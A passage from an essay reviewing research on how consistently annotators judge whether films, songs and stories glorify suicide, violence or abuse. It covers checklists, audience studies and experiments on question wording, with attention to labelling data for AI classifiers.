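| What is said sensationalises, normalises or criminalises the suicide | 0.74 |
| The character is a figure of attachment or a model | 0.71 |
| The character speaks of suicidal thoughts beforehand | 0.55 |
| Suicide is presented as a solution | 0.49 |
| The film mentions a mental disorder | 0.38 |
| The actor plays the scene with exaggerated emotion | 0.37 |

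According to the paper's abstract, every item had a κ of 0.7 or more, but the results list five items at 0.60 or below. The text also truncates 0.49 and 0.37 to 0.4 and 0.3.

The researchers write that the grid assesses whether a film glamorises suicide, but none of the 41 items uses that word. The item with the closest wording is about what is said, and raters agreed on it fairly well (κ = 0.74). But a film gets a "yes" on this item whether its characters treat suicide as normal or condemn it as a crime, so two raters can agree on "yes" without agreeing on whether the film presents suicide favourably or critically.

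The item "Suicide is presented as a solution" is closer to endorsement, and raters agreed poorly on it. This fits the idea that people agree less about a work's attitude than about its events, but the other items fit it less well. Whether a film mentions a mental disorder seems like a question of fact, yet κ was only 0.38. The raters may have disagreed about whether visible despair counts as a mention, or one answer may have been rare, which would lower κ. Triviality, which is clearly a matter of presentation, had a κ of 0.91.

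The sample of 30 scenes is too small to rank the items with confidence. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, coders would disagree on about eight scenes for a failing item with a κ of 0.49 and about four for an acceptable item with a κ of 0.74.

The two raters in *Construction and Validation of an Analytical Grid about Video Representations of Suicide* had worked on the project and had discussed the problem items with each other. That is a sensible way to improve a checklist, but it leaves open whether people outside the project, with only the written grid, would agree as closely. When a peer reviewer objected that two raters were too few, the researchers replied that good reliability showed the scale "doesn't leave room for subjectivity", but it shows only that these two people answered most items alike.

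Another reviewer questioned the grid's validity, meaning whether it measures what it is meant to. The reviewer pointed out that only the first two items deal with the kind of character, so the score could be misleading for a villain's suicide, which viewers are less likely to imitate. The authors answered that identification with villains depended more on how audiences respond than on what the video contains. The reviewer also argued that *13 Reasons Why* would have been a very different series if it had shown that the girl had a mental illness and that her death was preventable. Those changes would alter only two of the 41 items, and because all items count equally, a camera angle affects the score as much as the message that nobody could have helped. The authors had considered giving important items more weight but decided against it, partly because doing so would introduce subjectivity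 and affect agreement between raters.

The researchers tested the score against viewers' reactions by having nine students watch seven scenes each and report how strongly they identified with the character. Each extra point on the grid was associated with 0.48 more points of identification on a 40-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.92). This is modest evidence that the features affect viewers, but not that the score tracks glamorisation, because people can identify strongly with a character whose death the film treats as a terrible waste.

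*Screened Realities*, a later study of youth suicide in 11 films, reports MoVIES totals averaged over two raters. Some of these averages, including 13.5, 16.5 and 25.5, end in a half point, which can happen only when the raters' totals differ. Even identical totals can hide disagreement, since one rater may have ticked an item about lighting and the other an item about suicide as a solution.

### Events, roles and rare labels

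*This is the End*, a study of death in 60 popular films, more cleanly separates agreement on what happens in a story from agreement on what it means there. Two coders both analysed 12 of the films. They chose the same main death-related event in 11 and settled the twelfth by discussion. They then agreed perfectly on whether a character dies and whether there is an attack, but less on the role of death in the story's underlying structure (α = 0.72) and surface structure (α = 0.67).

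Even these lower scores reach Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions, so trained coders can evidently make some interpretive judgments fairly consistently. But they judged what role a death plays in the plot, not whether the film approves of it, and 12 films is a very small sample.

*The Tool for Evaluating Media Portrayals of Suicide (TEMPOS)* describes a scale for rating news reports, with glamorisation among its criteria. Researchers used it to rate 220 articles, most of them about the deaths of two celebrities in 2018, and raw agreement across all criteria was 81%. However, very few articles glamorised suicide, and κ was markedly lower for rare features like this, so the researchers reported both measures. These results may not carry over to fiction, because journalists usually speak in their own voice.

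### A satire that fails the checklist

A checklist can give the wrong result even when its coders agree completely. Suppose an invented film follows a small-town sheriff who is handsome, polite and good with children, and who shoots people for littering. His victims drop out of the frame without a sound. After each shooting the townspeople cheer, the mayor gives him another medal, and nobody objects. By the last scene he has killed most of the town, and he unveils a statue of himself and bows to rows of empty chairs.

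The film is a satire of people who will admire anyone with a badge. Coders using the rules of the National Television Violence Study could fill in the form like this:

| Measure | Likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Good and bad, so counted as good | He helps children and kills neighbours |
| Justified | Disputed | The town approves, but the offence is littering |
| Rewards | Yes | Cheers and medals |
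| Punishment | No | Nobody condemns or stops him |
| Pain | None | The victims fall silently |
| Humour | Yes | The shootings are comic |
| Anti-violence theme | No | The film meets none of the four criteria |

A programme has an anti-violence theme if it presents alternatives to violence, has its main characters repeatedly discuss the consequences, emphasises pain and suffering, or consistently makes punishments outweigh rewards. The sheriff film does none of these, because a deadpan satire leaves the audience to condemn the violence. Its satirical point lies largely in the contrast between the killings and the applause, which the coding form has no way to record.

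Irony could make coders disagree about whether the violence is justified. One might answer "yes" because everyone in the film approves, and another "no" because the approval is absurd. The researchers could remove this disagreement by telling coders to go by the characters' reactions. But the satire would then fully match Kunkel's description of glamorised violence, and it could receive the same answers as a sincere film about a beloved sheriff who shoots bandits.

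The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a schoolteacher in a Western proposes negotiating with the bandits, the film ridicules him as a coward, and the hero saves the valley by shooting them all. A coder who applies the first criterion literally would record an anti-violence theme because the film has discussed an alternative to violence, but a coder who follows the codebook's general definition would not, because the film doesn't emphasise that violence is wrong.

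An obvious fix is to add an item on whether the film mocks its hero. That would detect the mockery of the sheriff, but coders would again have to make the interpretive judgment that the checklist was meant to avoid. A narrower item, such as whether the film shows damage that its characters ignore, would be easier to code and would cover the empty chairs. But another satirist might use cheerful music or an absurdly grateful widow instead, which the new item would miss, as we would expect from McDowell's argument about thick concepts.

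The misclassification matters more for some uses of the score than for others. A few misclassified satires would hardly change an estimate of how much television violence goes unpunished. A high risk score could also be right for a six-year-old, who might miss the satire and see only a popular man with a gun. It would still be wrong as a description of the film, and someone who used it to decide whether the film glorifies murder would restrict a work that condemns it.

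## Audience studies: the same work read as mockery and as approval

Coders following a checklist could record the sheriff film in the previous section as glamorised violence even if every viewer got the joke. To find out whether audiences do get such jokes, researchers have asked untrained viewers how they interpret a work. The best-known studies concern two American television satires, each about a man whose opinions the writers meant to ridicule.

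### Archie Bunker's admirers

*All in the Family* began on the US network CBS in January 1971. Its main character, Archie Bunker, works on a loading dock, uses slurs for Black people, Jews and Puerto Ricans, and argues with Mike, his liberal son-in-law. In a statement introducing the first episode, CBS said the program would make prejudice a source of laughter to show "just how absurd" it was (quoted in Porter, *Introduction*).

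Opponents of prejudice disagreed about whether this would work. Johnson's 1976 master's thesis, *The Relationship of Dogmatism Scale Responses to the Detection of the Satire*, reports that the director of the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, thought the show would justify bigotry. The Los Angeles chapter of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave the show an award for promoting racial harmony.

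For *Archie Bunker's Bigotry* (1974), the social psychologists Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach surveyed 237 white high school students in a small Midwestern town and 130 Canadian adults drawn from voting records. Each person answered eleven questions about the show and six meant to measure prejudice. Vidmar and Rokeach split each sample at its median prejudice score and compared the halves. The table shows where the halves differed significantly, according to Johnson.

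| The more prejudiced half was more likely to | American students | Canadian adults |
|---|---|---|
| Admire Archie over Mike | Yes | Yes |
| Think Archie wins in the end | Yes | Yes |
| Think Archie makes more sense than Mike | Yes | Not significantly |
| Condone Archie's slurs | Not significantly | Yes |
| Miss that the show pokes fun at Archie | Not reported | Yes |
| Watch the show often | Yes | Not reported |

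In both halves of both samples, most people thought Mike made more sense, so the differences between the halves don't mean that most prejudiced viewers took Archie's side. The two halves also found the show about equally funny. "More prejudiced" meant only scoring above the sample's median, so in a tolerant town the group could include people with fairly mild views.

Later summaries make the result sound more clear-cut. Longreads reports that most bigoted viewers didn't see the programme as satire. CJR's *Opening Minds*, a column on media research, describes liberals who saw Archie as the butt of the show and conservatives who saw him as its hero, although the study grouped people by prejudice, not politics.

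The questions also measured different things. The question about admiring Archie measured the viewer's own response, which may differ from the response the work prescribes, as Gaut's account of endorsement implies. The question about whether Archie makes sense measured the viewer's opinion about race or politics, and the question about whether he wins measured a judgment about the plot. Only the question about poking fun concerned the show's attitude.

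A viewer could therefore admire Archie and still see that the writers were satirising his views on race. *Normalization of the Bigot* (Raney, 1981) reports that people who liked him described him as honest, hard-working and kind enough to let his daughter and son-in-law live with him.

### Weaker and mixed results

According to Porter, John Brigham and Linda Giesbrecht objected that Vidmar and Rokeach had never validated their prejudice measure and had surveyed only white people. In 1973, they studied 118 white and 71 Black adults in a Southern city. Among white respondents, prejudice correlated with liking Archie, agreeing with him and accepting his racial views as valid. Among Black respondents, it correlated with none of these, though the more prejudiced said they knew many white people like Archie. Neither group showed a strong relationship between prejudice and how often people watched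 the show. Brigham and Giesbrecht got similar results when they repeated the study in 1975.

The pattern probably differed by race because prejudiced white viewers could agree with Archie when he used slurs, while Black viewers who distrusted white people had no reason to side with him.

A survey of 233 adults in Portland, Maine, found a weaker effect. It measured authoritarianism, a tendency to defer to authority that often accompanies prejudice. Highly authoritarian viewers judged Archie only slightly more favourably than other viewers did. Viewers in general saw him as a likeable loser, disagreed with him and thought he was unlike them. Authoritarianism was unrelated to watching the show.

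Researchers cannot easily tell from a one-off survey whether people choose programmes that suit their views, interpret them to suit those views, or remember only the parts that do. *Archie Bunker in a Foreign Culture* (1976) set out to examine all three by following the reactions of a national sample of 503 Dutch people over eight broadcasts. It also examined whether Dutch viewers thought the show was only about America. That could matter a good deal, because a prejudiced Dutch viewer might easily recognise the mockery if he thought it was aimed at Americans.

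Johnson tested whether the effect extended to a group that Archie insults. In May 1976, 92 pupils at a private school in Dallas, 33 of them Jewish, answered questions about the show and completed a scale of dogmatism, or closed-mindedness. Johnson expected open-minded Jewish pupils to be more likely to see Archie as the character the show mocks. They weren't, and the other three predictions also failed. Of the 42 relationships tested in the thesis, one was statistically significant, and about two would be expected by chance alone.

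This is weak evidence against Vidmar and Rokeach. With 33 pupils, the test could have missed a small or moderate effect, and dogmatism isn't the same as prejudice. The show had also been running for five years, so pupils had plenty of time to learn how to interpret it.

### What the Dallas pupils agreed on

Johnson's raw counts are more useful here than the failed predictions, because they show how the same pupils answered different kinds of question about one show. The last column of the table, calculated from those counts, gives the chance that two randomly chosen pupils would answer differently.

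| Question | Answers | Chance that two pupils differ |
|---|---|---|
| Which man usually makes better sense? | Mike 84, Archie 5 | 11% |
| Does Archie generally win or lose? | Loses 61, wins 22 | 39% |
| Whom does the show make the most fun of? | Edith 47, Archie 34, Mike 8 | 57% |
| Who is the butt of the most jokes? | Mike 49, Edith 21, Archie 17 | 59% |

Nearly all the pupils agreed about who was right. They agreed less about how the plots turned out, and they were badly split over whom the show makes fun of. They split partly because the last two questions offered four characters to choose from. But even if answers to the third question are counted only as Archie or not Archie, two randomly chosen pupils would differ 48% of the time, close to the 50% maximum for a yes/no question.

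The answers also changed a lot with the wording. More than half the pupils said Mike was the butt of the most jokes, but fewer than one in ten said the show made the most fun of him. They may have been distinguishing Archie's jokes, which are often about Mike, from the show's own mockery, just as readers can distinguish a character's approval from the work's.

Neither question is a good test of whether someone understood the satire. Most pupils thought the show made the most fun of Edith, Archie's wife, who isn't a bigot. A pupil could give that answer and still see that the writers thought Archie's views were ridiculous. Johnson took these questions from Vidmar and Rokeach, so the claim that prejudiced viewers missed the satire depends partly on the same imperfect questions.

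### Did Stephen Colbert mean it?

On the satirical late-night programme *The Colbert Report*, the comedian Stephen Colbert played a conservative pundit of the same name and rarely broke character. For *The Irony of Satire* (2009), LaMarre, Landreville and Beam showed 332 students at a Midwestern university a three-minute clip of him interviewing Amy Goodman, a left-wing radio host. He introduces her as a "super liberal lefty", tells her that conservatives are right and liberals wrong, and defends embedding journalists with American troops in Iraq.

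All the students saw the same clip. The paper describes its data as coming from an experiment, but the study is a survey about one piece of television, because there was no second version to compare it with. The students placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative and rated statements about Colbert from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows how much the ratings rose with each step towards "very conservative", after allowing for sex, race, age, income, party and how often the student watched the show.

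| Statement | Rise per step (standard error) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Colbert means what he says about liberals (three ratings combined) | 0.377 (0.077) | below 0.001 |
| Colbert personally dislikes liberalism (two ratings combined) | 0.246 (0.044) | below 0.001 |
| Colbert is socially conservative | 0.119 (0.043) | below 0.01 |
| Colbert is a Republican | 0.089 (0.047) | 0.06 |
| Colbert was funny in the clip | 0.017 (0.044) | above 0.1 |

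The study in the first row comes closest to measuring perceived endorsement. One of its three ratings measured whether students thought Colbert was only pretending to joke and sincerely believed that liberals were wrong. Conservative students were more likely to think so, and the result was statistically significant. In Booth's terms, they more often read the pundit as a reliable narrator.

But the effect is modest. Adding political ideology to the analysis raised the share of variation it explained from 16.8% to 23.1%, so most of the differences between students had other sources. One was sex, with men less likely than women to think that Colbert meant what he said. That gap was about as large as the gap between students four steps apart on the seven-step political scale.

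The ratings also suggest that the students were more uncertain than firmly divided. Their average rating of whether Colbert is socially conservative was 2.99, almost exactly neutral. The model estimates an average of about 2.7 for very liberal students and about 3.4 for very conservative ones. These averages are much too close to the middle to support CJR's summary that liberals see a liberal playing a part and that both groups think he is on their side.

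His average funniness rating was 2.89, just below neutral, so it is also a slight exaggeration to say that both sides found him funny. The study did not find that either side was more amused than the other.

Some of the statements were ambiguous because the performer and his character share a name. A student who understood the act might still agree that "Stephen Colbert is socially conservative", meaning the character. The statement about pretending to joke is harder to misread this way, so the first row of the table is more reliable evidence.

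Unfamiliarity with the show can't explain much of the disagreement, because about 95% of the students said they watched it at least sometimes. Those who watched more often were less likely to think Colbert meant what he said, but the political difference remained after controlling for how often they watched.

LaMarre and colleagues blame Colbert's deadpan manner. They contrast him with Jon Stewart of *The Daily Show*, who laughs at himself and comments on his own jokes, so viewers can tell where he stands. This explanation is plausible, but the students saw no clip of Stewart, so the study doesn't test it.

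The study also found that students' opinions about embedded journalists matched the opinions they attributed to Colbert. LaMarre and colleagues suggest that what students thought Colbert believed influenced their own views. The influence could equally run the other way, with students assuming that a comedian they watched agreed with them. The survey measured both at once, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

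### The same lyrics labelled rap or country

Surveys like these can show that attitudes and interpretations are correlated, but not that one causes the other. Experiments on song lyrics come closer to showing a cause because researchers control what readers believe about a text while keeping its words the same.

In *Bad Rap for Rap* (1996), Carrie Fried showed people lyrics from a folk song about a man who shoots a sheriff's deputy. She told some of them that the lyrics were rap and others that they were country or folk. The rap group found the lyrics more objectionable, worried more about their consequences and was more willing to support regulation. Attributing the lyrics to a Black singer instead of a white one had a similar effect.

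*The Threatening Nature of "Rap" Music* (Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich, 2016) repeated the comparison between rap and country, first with the same lyrics and then with different ones. Both times, readers judged the lyrics more offensive, more literal and in greater need of regulation when they were labelled rap. A third experiment also varied the songwriter's race and found that it had no effect. The evidence is therefore stronger for an effect of the genre label than for an effect of the performer's race.

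Nobody in these experiments was asked whether the song glorified murder. The question about literalness is the most relevant, because someone who takes "I shot him" as a confession has treated the singer and the character as the same person. The students in Göttingen faced a similar choice, without any misleading label, when they judged whether an author shared a narrator's opinion, and they often disagreed.

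A genre label can be a fair guide to interpretation. For example, readers understand *A Modest Proposal* better once they learn it is satire. But the label "rap" gives no good reason to take a violent boast literally, since rappers often perform invented or exaggerated characters. The readers were probably applying a stereotype about the people who write rap.

Researchers who collect judgments of glorification must therefore decide whether to show annotators a story's title, author and genre. Hiding this information would keep out stereotypes of this kind but would also remove clues that a careful reader would use. One solution is to show it to some annotators and not others, then see which verdicts differ.

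### Public arguments about *13 Reasons Why*

Newspaper articles about *13 Reasons Why* often contained both criticism and praise. Of the 71 articles in the Canadian study described in the previous section, 57 raised the issue of glorifying suicide and 53 (74.6%) credited the series with promoting discussion, so at least 39 did both.

Unlike the two sides in the quarrel over Archie Bunker, the two claims about the series don't contradict each other. A drama could start useful conversations in most families and still endanger a few vulnerable viewers. Wang and Parris (2021), in *Popular media as a double-edged sword*, accept both possibilities. They divided the first season into 660 scenes and checked the 65 that dealt with teenage suicide against the World Health Organization's advice to the media. They commend the producers' good intentions and care, but say the series could have done more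 to promote professional help and reduce the risk to viewers.

Much of the criticism concerned a graphic scene of the main character's death. Suicide prevention experts feared that viewers might imitate it, and the scene was eventually cut. A scene's detail could make it dangerous even if the series doesn't present suicide as admirable and its makers meant the scene to be unbearable to watch. A newspaper article that says a series "glorifies" suicide may mean that the series presents suicide approvingly, shows too much, or might lead someone to copy it. Counts of newspaper articles can't distinguish these meanings.

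An annotator who has followed such a debate may bring all three meanings to the task. If one flags a scene as dangerous and another passes it because the story plainly mourns the death, they may still agree about the story's attitude.

### How much attitudes add to disagreement

A real difference between groups can explain little of the disagreement between individuals. Suppose half of a novel's readers are liberal and half are conservative, and 30% of the liberals and 50% of the conservatives think it approves of its violent hero. Despite this large political gap, a randomly chosen liberal and conservative will disagree 50% of the time, the same rate as two conservatives and not much more than two liberals, who will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7).

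Pairs of readers disagree 48% of the time on average. Comparing only readers with the same politics would lower this to 46%. Recruiting like-minded annotators would therefore hardly improve the agreement score, because most of the disagreement is within each political group. Similarly, in the Colbert results, ideology adds only about six percentage points to the variation explained.

Attitudes have a much larger effect on the verdict. If three annotators decide by majority vote, an all-liberal panel would flag this novel about 22% of the time and an all-conservative panel 50% of the time. Both panels would have similarly poor agreement scores, so you couldn't tell from the scores that the choice of panel had more than doubled the chance of a flag.

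These studies can't be used to estimate how often readers disagree about ordinary fiction. Researchers chose *All in the Family* and *The Colbert Report* because people already suspected that audiences misread them, and Colbert's deadpan satire is unusually hard to interpret. The studies of song lyrics varied the label on a few short texts, so they show that a label can change a judgment but not how often it does.

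Trained annotators also work under different conditions from these viewers, who had no definition of approval and no practice examples. In the surveys about Archie Bunker, viewers answered from memory of a show they might have watched for years. Annotators with a written rule and a text to reread might notice irony that a casual viewer missed. Their attitudes could still affect their labels where the rule left room for judgment, and none of these studies measured how much of the difference between groups would remain after training.

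## Experiments that change the question put to annotators

Annotators may disagree about a story partly because of the question they were asked. Researchers can test this by giving the same texts to several groups and asking each group a different question. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on whether stories glorify harm. The closest experiments used tweets, photographs of clothes and dogs, and a language model reading fan fiction. They show that the wording of a question can change how much annotators agree and how often they say yes.

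### The same tweets under three sets of instructions

Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 people in the UK for their hate speech experiment and divided them into three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Every group labelled the same 200 tweets. The researchers chose tweets on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, so all 200 were hard cases.

One group of annotators gave their personal opinions. Another had to disregard personal feelings and apply detailed written criteria. A control group received only a one-sentence definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members.

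| Instructions | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

On average, two people giving their own opinions disagreed on about 26% of the tweets, while two people following the guidelines disagreed on about 6%. Changing the instructions therefore removed about three-quarters of the disagreement, even on tweets that had already divided people. Rare labels can't explain the difference in κ, because the implied chance agreement was similar in the two groups (about 67% and 71%).

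As the first section noted, such a gain shows that people can follow a rule, but they may still disagree with it. Röttger and colleagues report agreement within each group, but not how often the guidelines led to the label that most of the opinion group preferred. If the guidelines had classed every tweet containing a slur as hateful, including tweets that quote a slur to complain about it, annotators could have agreed almost perfectly on labels that many of them thought were wrong.

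The control group's result may matter more for rules about fiction. Its annotators, who were given a one-sentence definition, agreed with each other no more than those asked for their opinions, and both groups tended to split on the same tweets. The definition of glorification as "presenting a harmful act as admirable or desirable" is about as short, and it leaves annotators to decide what counts as admirable. By analogy, adding it to a question about glorification might barely affect agreement.

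The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the guidelines themselves. The control group's prompt also lacked the instruction to disregard personal feelings, so that instruction may have contributed.

### One language model playing ten annotators

Heineking tested a similar change on fan fiction but lacked the resources to recruit human annotators. He used Flan-T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, and told it to answer as ten invented people who differed in gender, race, education, age and politics. For each of three kinds of abuse, the model labelled 10,000 passages under three prompts:

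- **Broad:** imagine that you or your relatives have experienced abuse. Could you associate anything in the text with that experience, and does the text need a warning for abuse?
- **Category named:** the same question, but about emotional, physical or sexual abuse specifically.
- **Prescriptive:** does the text contain acts or consequences of that kind of abuse? A short list of examples follows.

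The table shows the average κ between pairs of simulated annotators.

| Prompt | Emotional abuse | Physical abuse | Sexual abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Category named | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Prescriptive | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

For sexual abuse, most of the gain came from naming the category. The prescriptive prompt then added examples, but it also replaced the question of how an imagined survivor would react with a question about what the text contained, so the scores can't show how much the examples helped.

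They are also weak evidence about people. All ten annotators were the same model, each with a different description in the prompt, so κ measures how much the description changed the model's answers. Real readers also differ in attention, experience and how they interpret a passage. Heineking cites research in which such prompts failed to reproduce a particular person's label more than half the time, although they were better at predicting which texts people would disagree about. He concludes that the effect still needs testing on human annotators.

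The individual passages are more useful because they show how a list of examples can lead every annotator to make the same mistake. The list for sexual abuse mentioned rape, assault and inappropriate touching, but not lack of consent. In one passage, the narrator says a man did things to them "without consent". Five of the ten simulated annotators flagged it under the broad prompt, and two did when the prompt named sexual abuse. None flagged it under the prescriptive prompt, a result Heineking considers a clear miss.

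Examples can also make a model too responsive to particular words. The list of examples for emotional abuse included "gaslighting", and all ten simulated annotators flagged 79% of the passages containing that noun, compared with 13% under the broad prompt. Heineking notes that characters who use the word are often talking about manipulation rather than practising it.

### Asking for facts and working out the verdict

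Researchers can ask annotators which relevant features a text has, rather than whether it breaks a rule, and then apply the rule themselves. The two methods should give the same verdicts if the rule depends only on those features, but Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that the verdicts differed.

They invented four simple rules and collected 2,000 items to judge under each. Each rule had three features, and an item broke the rule if it had any of them. For every item, 20 people said which features were present, without knowing about the rule. Another 20 read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then ticked the features that justified their answer. A larger share of the first group gave answers that implied a violation, and the last column of the table shows the average difference.

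| Items | Features that break the rule | Excess violations when asking only for facts |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of outfits | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
| Photographs of meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15–20 points |
| Photographs of dogs | Large; not well groomed; looks aggressive | 15–20 points |
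| Online comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

Verdicts on individual items differed significantly between methods for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals whose features were themselves disputed. With only 20 people per method, a difference on one item usually had to be around 20 to 30 points to count as significant, so these percentages leave out many smaller differences.

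The "any of three" rule doesn't fully explain the gap. It makes violations accumulate easily, since one ticked feature counts as a violation. But for 11 of the 12 features, people who knew the rule were also less likely to tick the feature when they considered it on its own.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap. When they told another group the context (for example, that the clothes were for an office or school) but not the rule, a significant gap remained. It made no significant difference whether people gave their verdict before or after considering the features, or whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it.

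The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they know that a "yes" means a violation. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is at worst a poor description, but ruling that it can't live in an apartment building could hurt its owner. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly.

Balagopalan and colleagues call the factual questions "descriptive" and the question about the rule "normative", but Röttger and colleagues use "descriptive" differently. Balagopalan and colleagues would class both of Röttger and colleagues' main prompts as descriptive, because even the prescriptive one asks whether a tweet meets the criteria for hate speech, not whether it violates a content policy.

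### The effect on trained models

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each kind of label and tested them on new items, treating the verdicts of people who knew the rule as correct. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and more likely to predict violations where people saw none. The average loss of accuracy was equivalent to adding 20–40% label noise to the training data or discarding 50–95% of it.

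On the online comments, training a small language model on direct verdicts instead of factual labels improved its accuracy by 5.54%. Keeping the factual labels and switching to a larger model improved it by only 2.12%. Both models are tiny by current standards, but a stronger model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because it could reproduce the factual labels more closely, including the extra violations.

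Whether the extra violations are errors depends on the model's purpose. A school that wants its dress code applied literally, for example, might prefer the stricter labels. The test assumes that people's direct verdicts are the right target, but Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether people should judge the facts first or reach a verdict and then justify it.

### Can a checklist replace the judgment?

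An AI developer might hope to avoid arguments about whether a story "glorifies" crime by calculating the answer from facts. Annotators would record whether the criminal is likeable, whether he profits and whether anyone condemns him, much as film coders do, and a formula would turn those records into a verdict.

People usually agree more about concrete features than about a work's attitude, which is a good reason to give annotators a checklist. A checklist also lets a writer see why the system flagged her story and object to a particular item. If the developer later decides that an unhappy ending should count for more, he can change the formula without asking annotators to reread every story.

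But the rules about dogs and dresses suited this approach unusually well. Each rule consisted entirely of its three features, and the researchers left out features that depended on anyone's intentions. They also rejected "sexually provocative" as a dress code item. Verdicts still differed. Glorification has no accepted list of features or formula for combining them, and some of the most relevant features concern what the author is trying to do.

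If people show the same leniency towards stories, a checklist will flag more stories than annotators would if asked directly whether each story breaks the rule. Small differences on each feature can add up. Suppose people asked only for facts tick each of three independent features in 20% of stories, while people who know the rule tick each in 15%. If any one feature counts as glorification, the first group's answers will flag 49% of stories and the second group's 39%.

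This leniency may not carry over to fiction. Online comments were the only texts in the study, and the gap was among the smallest for them. Some readers might also be stricter with a violent story than with an office outfit.

A developer could correct for leniency by requiring more features before flagging a story, but that won't fix a checklist that omits something important. If the satire about the murderous sheriff and a sincere film about a heroic sheriff get identical answers, any formula based on those answers will flag both or neither.

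A checklist therefore works better for recording an annotator's reasons than for replacing her verdict. In Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment, the people who knew the rule gave both their reasons and a verdict. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) similarly proposes that annotators record which guidelines they applied to each text. If two annotators disagreed about a story, a developer could then see whether they relied on different guidelines or applied the same one differently.

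### When better instructions aren't enough

Revising the instructions doesn't always produce reliable labels. In the study of deleted German TikTok posts, α for intolerance was still only 0.48 after codebook revisions and repeated discussions. Ruiz and colleagues found much higher agreement on whether a post was political (0.81), but lower agreement on whether it conveyed something inspiring, touching or thought-provoking (0.38). About 37% of answers to the last question were yes, so the low score can't be due to yes answers being rare.

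The codebook was fairly detailed. Under intolerance, it listed expressions of exclusion, attempts to limit people's rights, hostility towards outsiders and derogatory symbols, with separate examples for words, images and sound. But several examples required the same kind of judgment as the original question. For instance, annotators had to decide whether background music was contemptuous or just gloomy to tell if it "underscores a sense of judgment or rejection".

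Guidelines on glorification could easily have the same problem. Telling annotators to look for an "admiring tone" or "heroic framing" rewords the judgment they disagreed on. A more useful guideline would specify how to label a passage in which the narrator sounds cheerful and the victim is crying.

Ruiz and colleagues blame much of the difficulty on implicit intolerance, which can arise from the combination of words, pictures and sound. They don't report agreement before the revisions, so the revisions may have helped a lot, though not enough. The result doesn't contradict the Twitter experiment. Tweets are simpler than videos, and the criteria for hate speech may have been easier to apply than those for intolerance.

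### Splitting a label to find the disagreement

A single yes/no label can combine several judgments, and researchers can sometimes separate them afterwards. *A Decomposition-Based Approach for Evaluating and Analyzing Inter-Annotator Disagreement* (Levi, Rappoport and Shenhav) did this with 2,209 sentences from news articles. Annotators had marked whether each sentence contained a complication, a resolution or a success, which are three elements of a typical plot. Their average agreement (κ) was 0.71.

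The researchers first measured how well two annotators agreed on whether a sentence contained any plot element, and κ was 0.70. They then removed the sentences where the annotators disagreed on this question and recalculated agreement on the three elements for the rest. The average κ rose to 0.83, so much of the disagreement was about whether a sentence had any plot element rather than which ones it had.

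Some of that increase was inevitable, because every discarded sentence contained a disagreement. If one annotator found a plot and the other didn't, they must have disagreed about at least one element. The researchers also tried all 127 ways of dividing the possible labels in two, and some raised agreement more. Separating sentences with exactly one element from all the others raised it to 0.90. The method can show where disagreements are concentrated, but it doesn't prove that settling the first question would make people agree on the second.

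A better rule might settle some disagreements between annotators. One sentence mentioned a computer hack without describing it, and only one annotator counted this as a complication. A rule about events that a text merely mentions could settle such cases. Another sentence reported that a company had rebranded itself to target the luxury market. One annotator saw this as the resolution of a problem and the other didn't. Levi and colleagues think a general rule would be unlikely to help there, because the annotators interpreted a particular phrase differently.

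The same approach would suit glorification. Suppose two readers disagree about whether 24 of 100 crime stories glorify the crime. For each story, they have also answered two simpler questions: whether the narrator approves of the crime, and whether the work shares his view. In 5 of the disputed stories, they disagree about the narrator. In another 7, they agree about the narrator but not about the work. In the remaining 12, they agree on both points and still give different verdicts. Training in identifying a narrator's attitude might help with the first 5, but a clearer definition of "glorify" would be more useful for the last 12.

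Levi and colleagues split their labels after annotation. They warn that splitting a task beforehand can build the researchers' assumptions into the data. A reader who has just answered two questions about the narrator may give the narrator too much weight in her verdict, so some readers should answer only the main question.

### An experiment for fiction

A decisive experiment would give readers the same stories under four wordings of the question. For stories about robbery, the wordings could be:

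| Wording | What readers answer |
|---|---|
| Personal opinion | Do you personally feel that this story glorifies the robbery? |
| Short definition | Does this story glorify the robbery, meaning that it presents it as admirable or desirable? |
| Detailed rule | Does this story break the rule against glorifying robbery? The rule lists five features, says that any three are enough and gives worked examples. |
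| Facts only | Which of the same five features does this story have? Readers see the same examples of each feature but no mention of glorification or of a rule. |

Half the readers given each wording would see only the robbery scene and half would read the whole story, which makes eight groups. With 60 stories and 20 readers per story in each group, the experiment would need 9,600 judgments, or 1,200 people reading eight stories each.

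The choice of stories matters as much as the wording. Some should plainly glorify or condemn the robber, to check that readers are paying attention. Others should have divided readers in a pilot study. The rest should be matched pairs with the same events, one sincere and one satirical. None should be famous, because readers might repeat what they had heard about them.

Comparing the first three wordings would show whether a definition improves agreement and whether a detailed rule improves it further. Comparing the detailed rule with the factual questions would show whether the gap Balagopalan and colleagues found also exists for fiction. Both would use the same features and formula, so any difference in verdicts would come from whether readers knew they were applying a rule.

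Researchers would need to compare the verdicts as well as the agreement scores. If the detailed rule produced a κ of 0.80 but led to most of the satires being flagged that readers had cleared when giving their own opinions, its verdicts would be consistent but wouldn't match what those readers mean by "glorify". With 20 readers per group, the comparison would be imprecise for any one story but much more precise across all 60.

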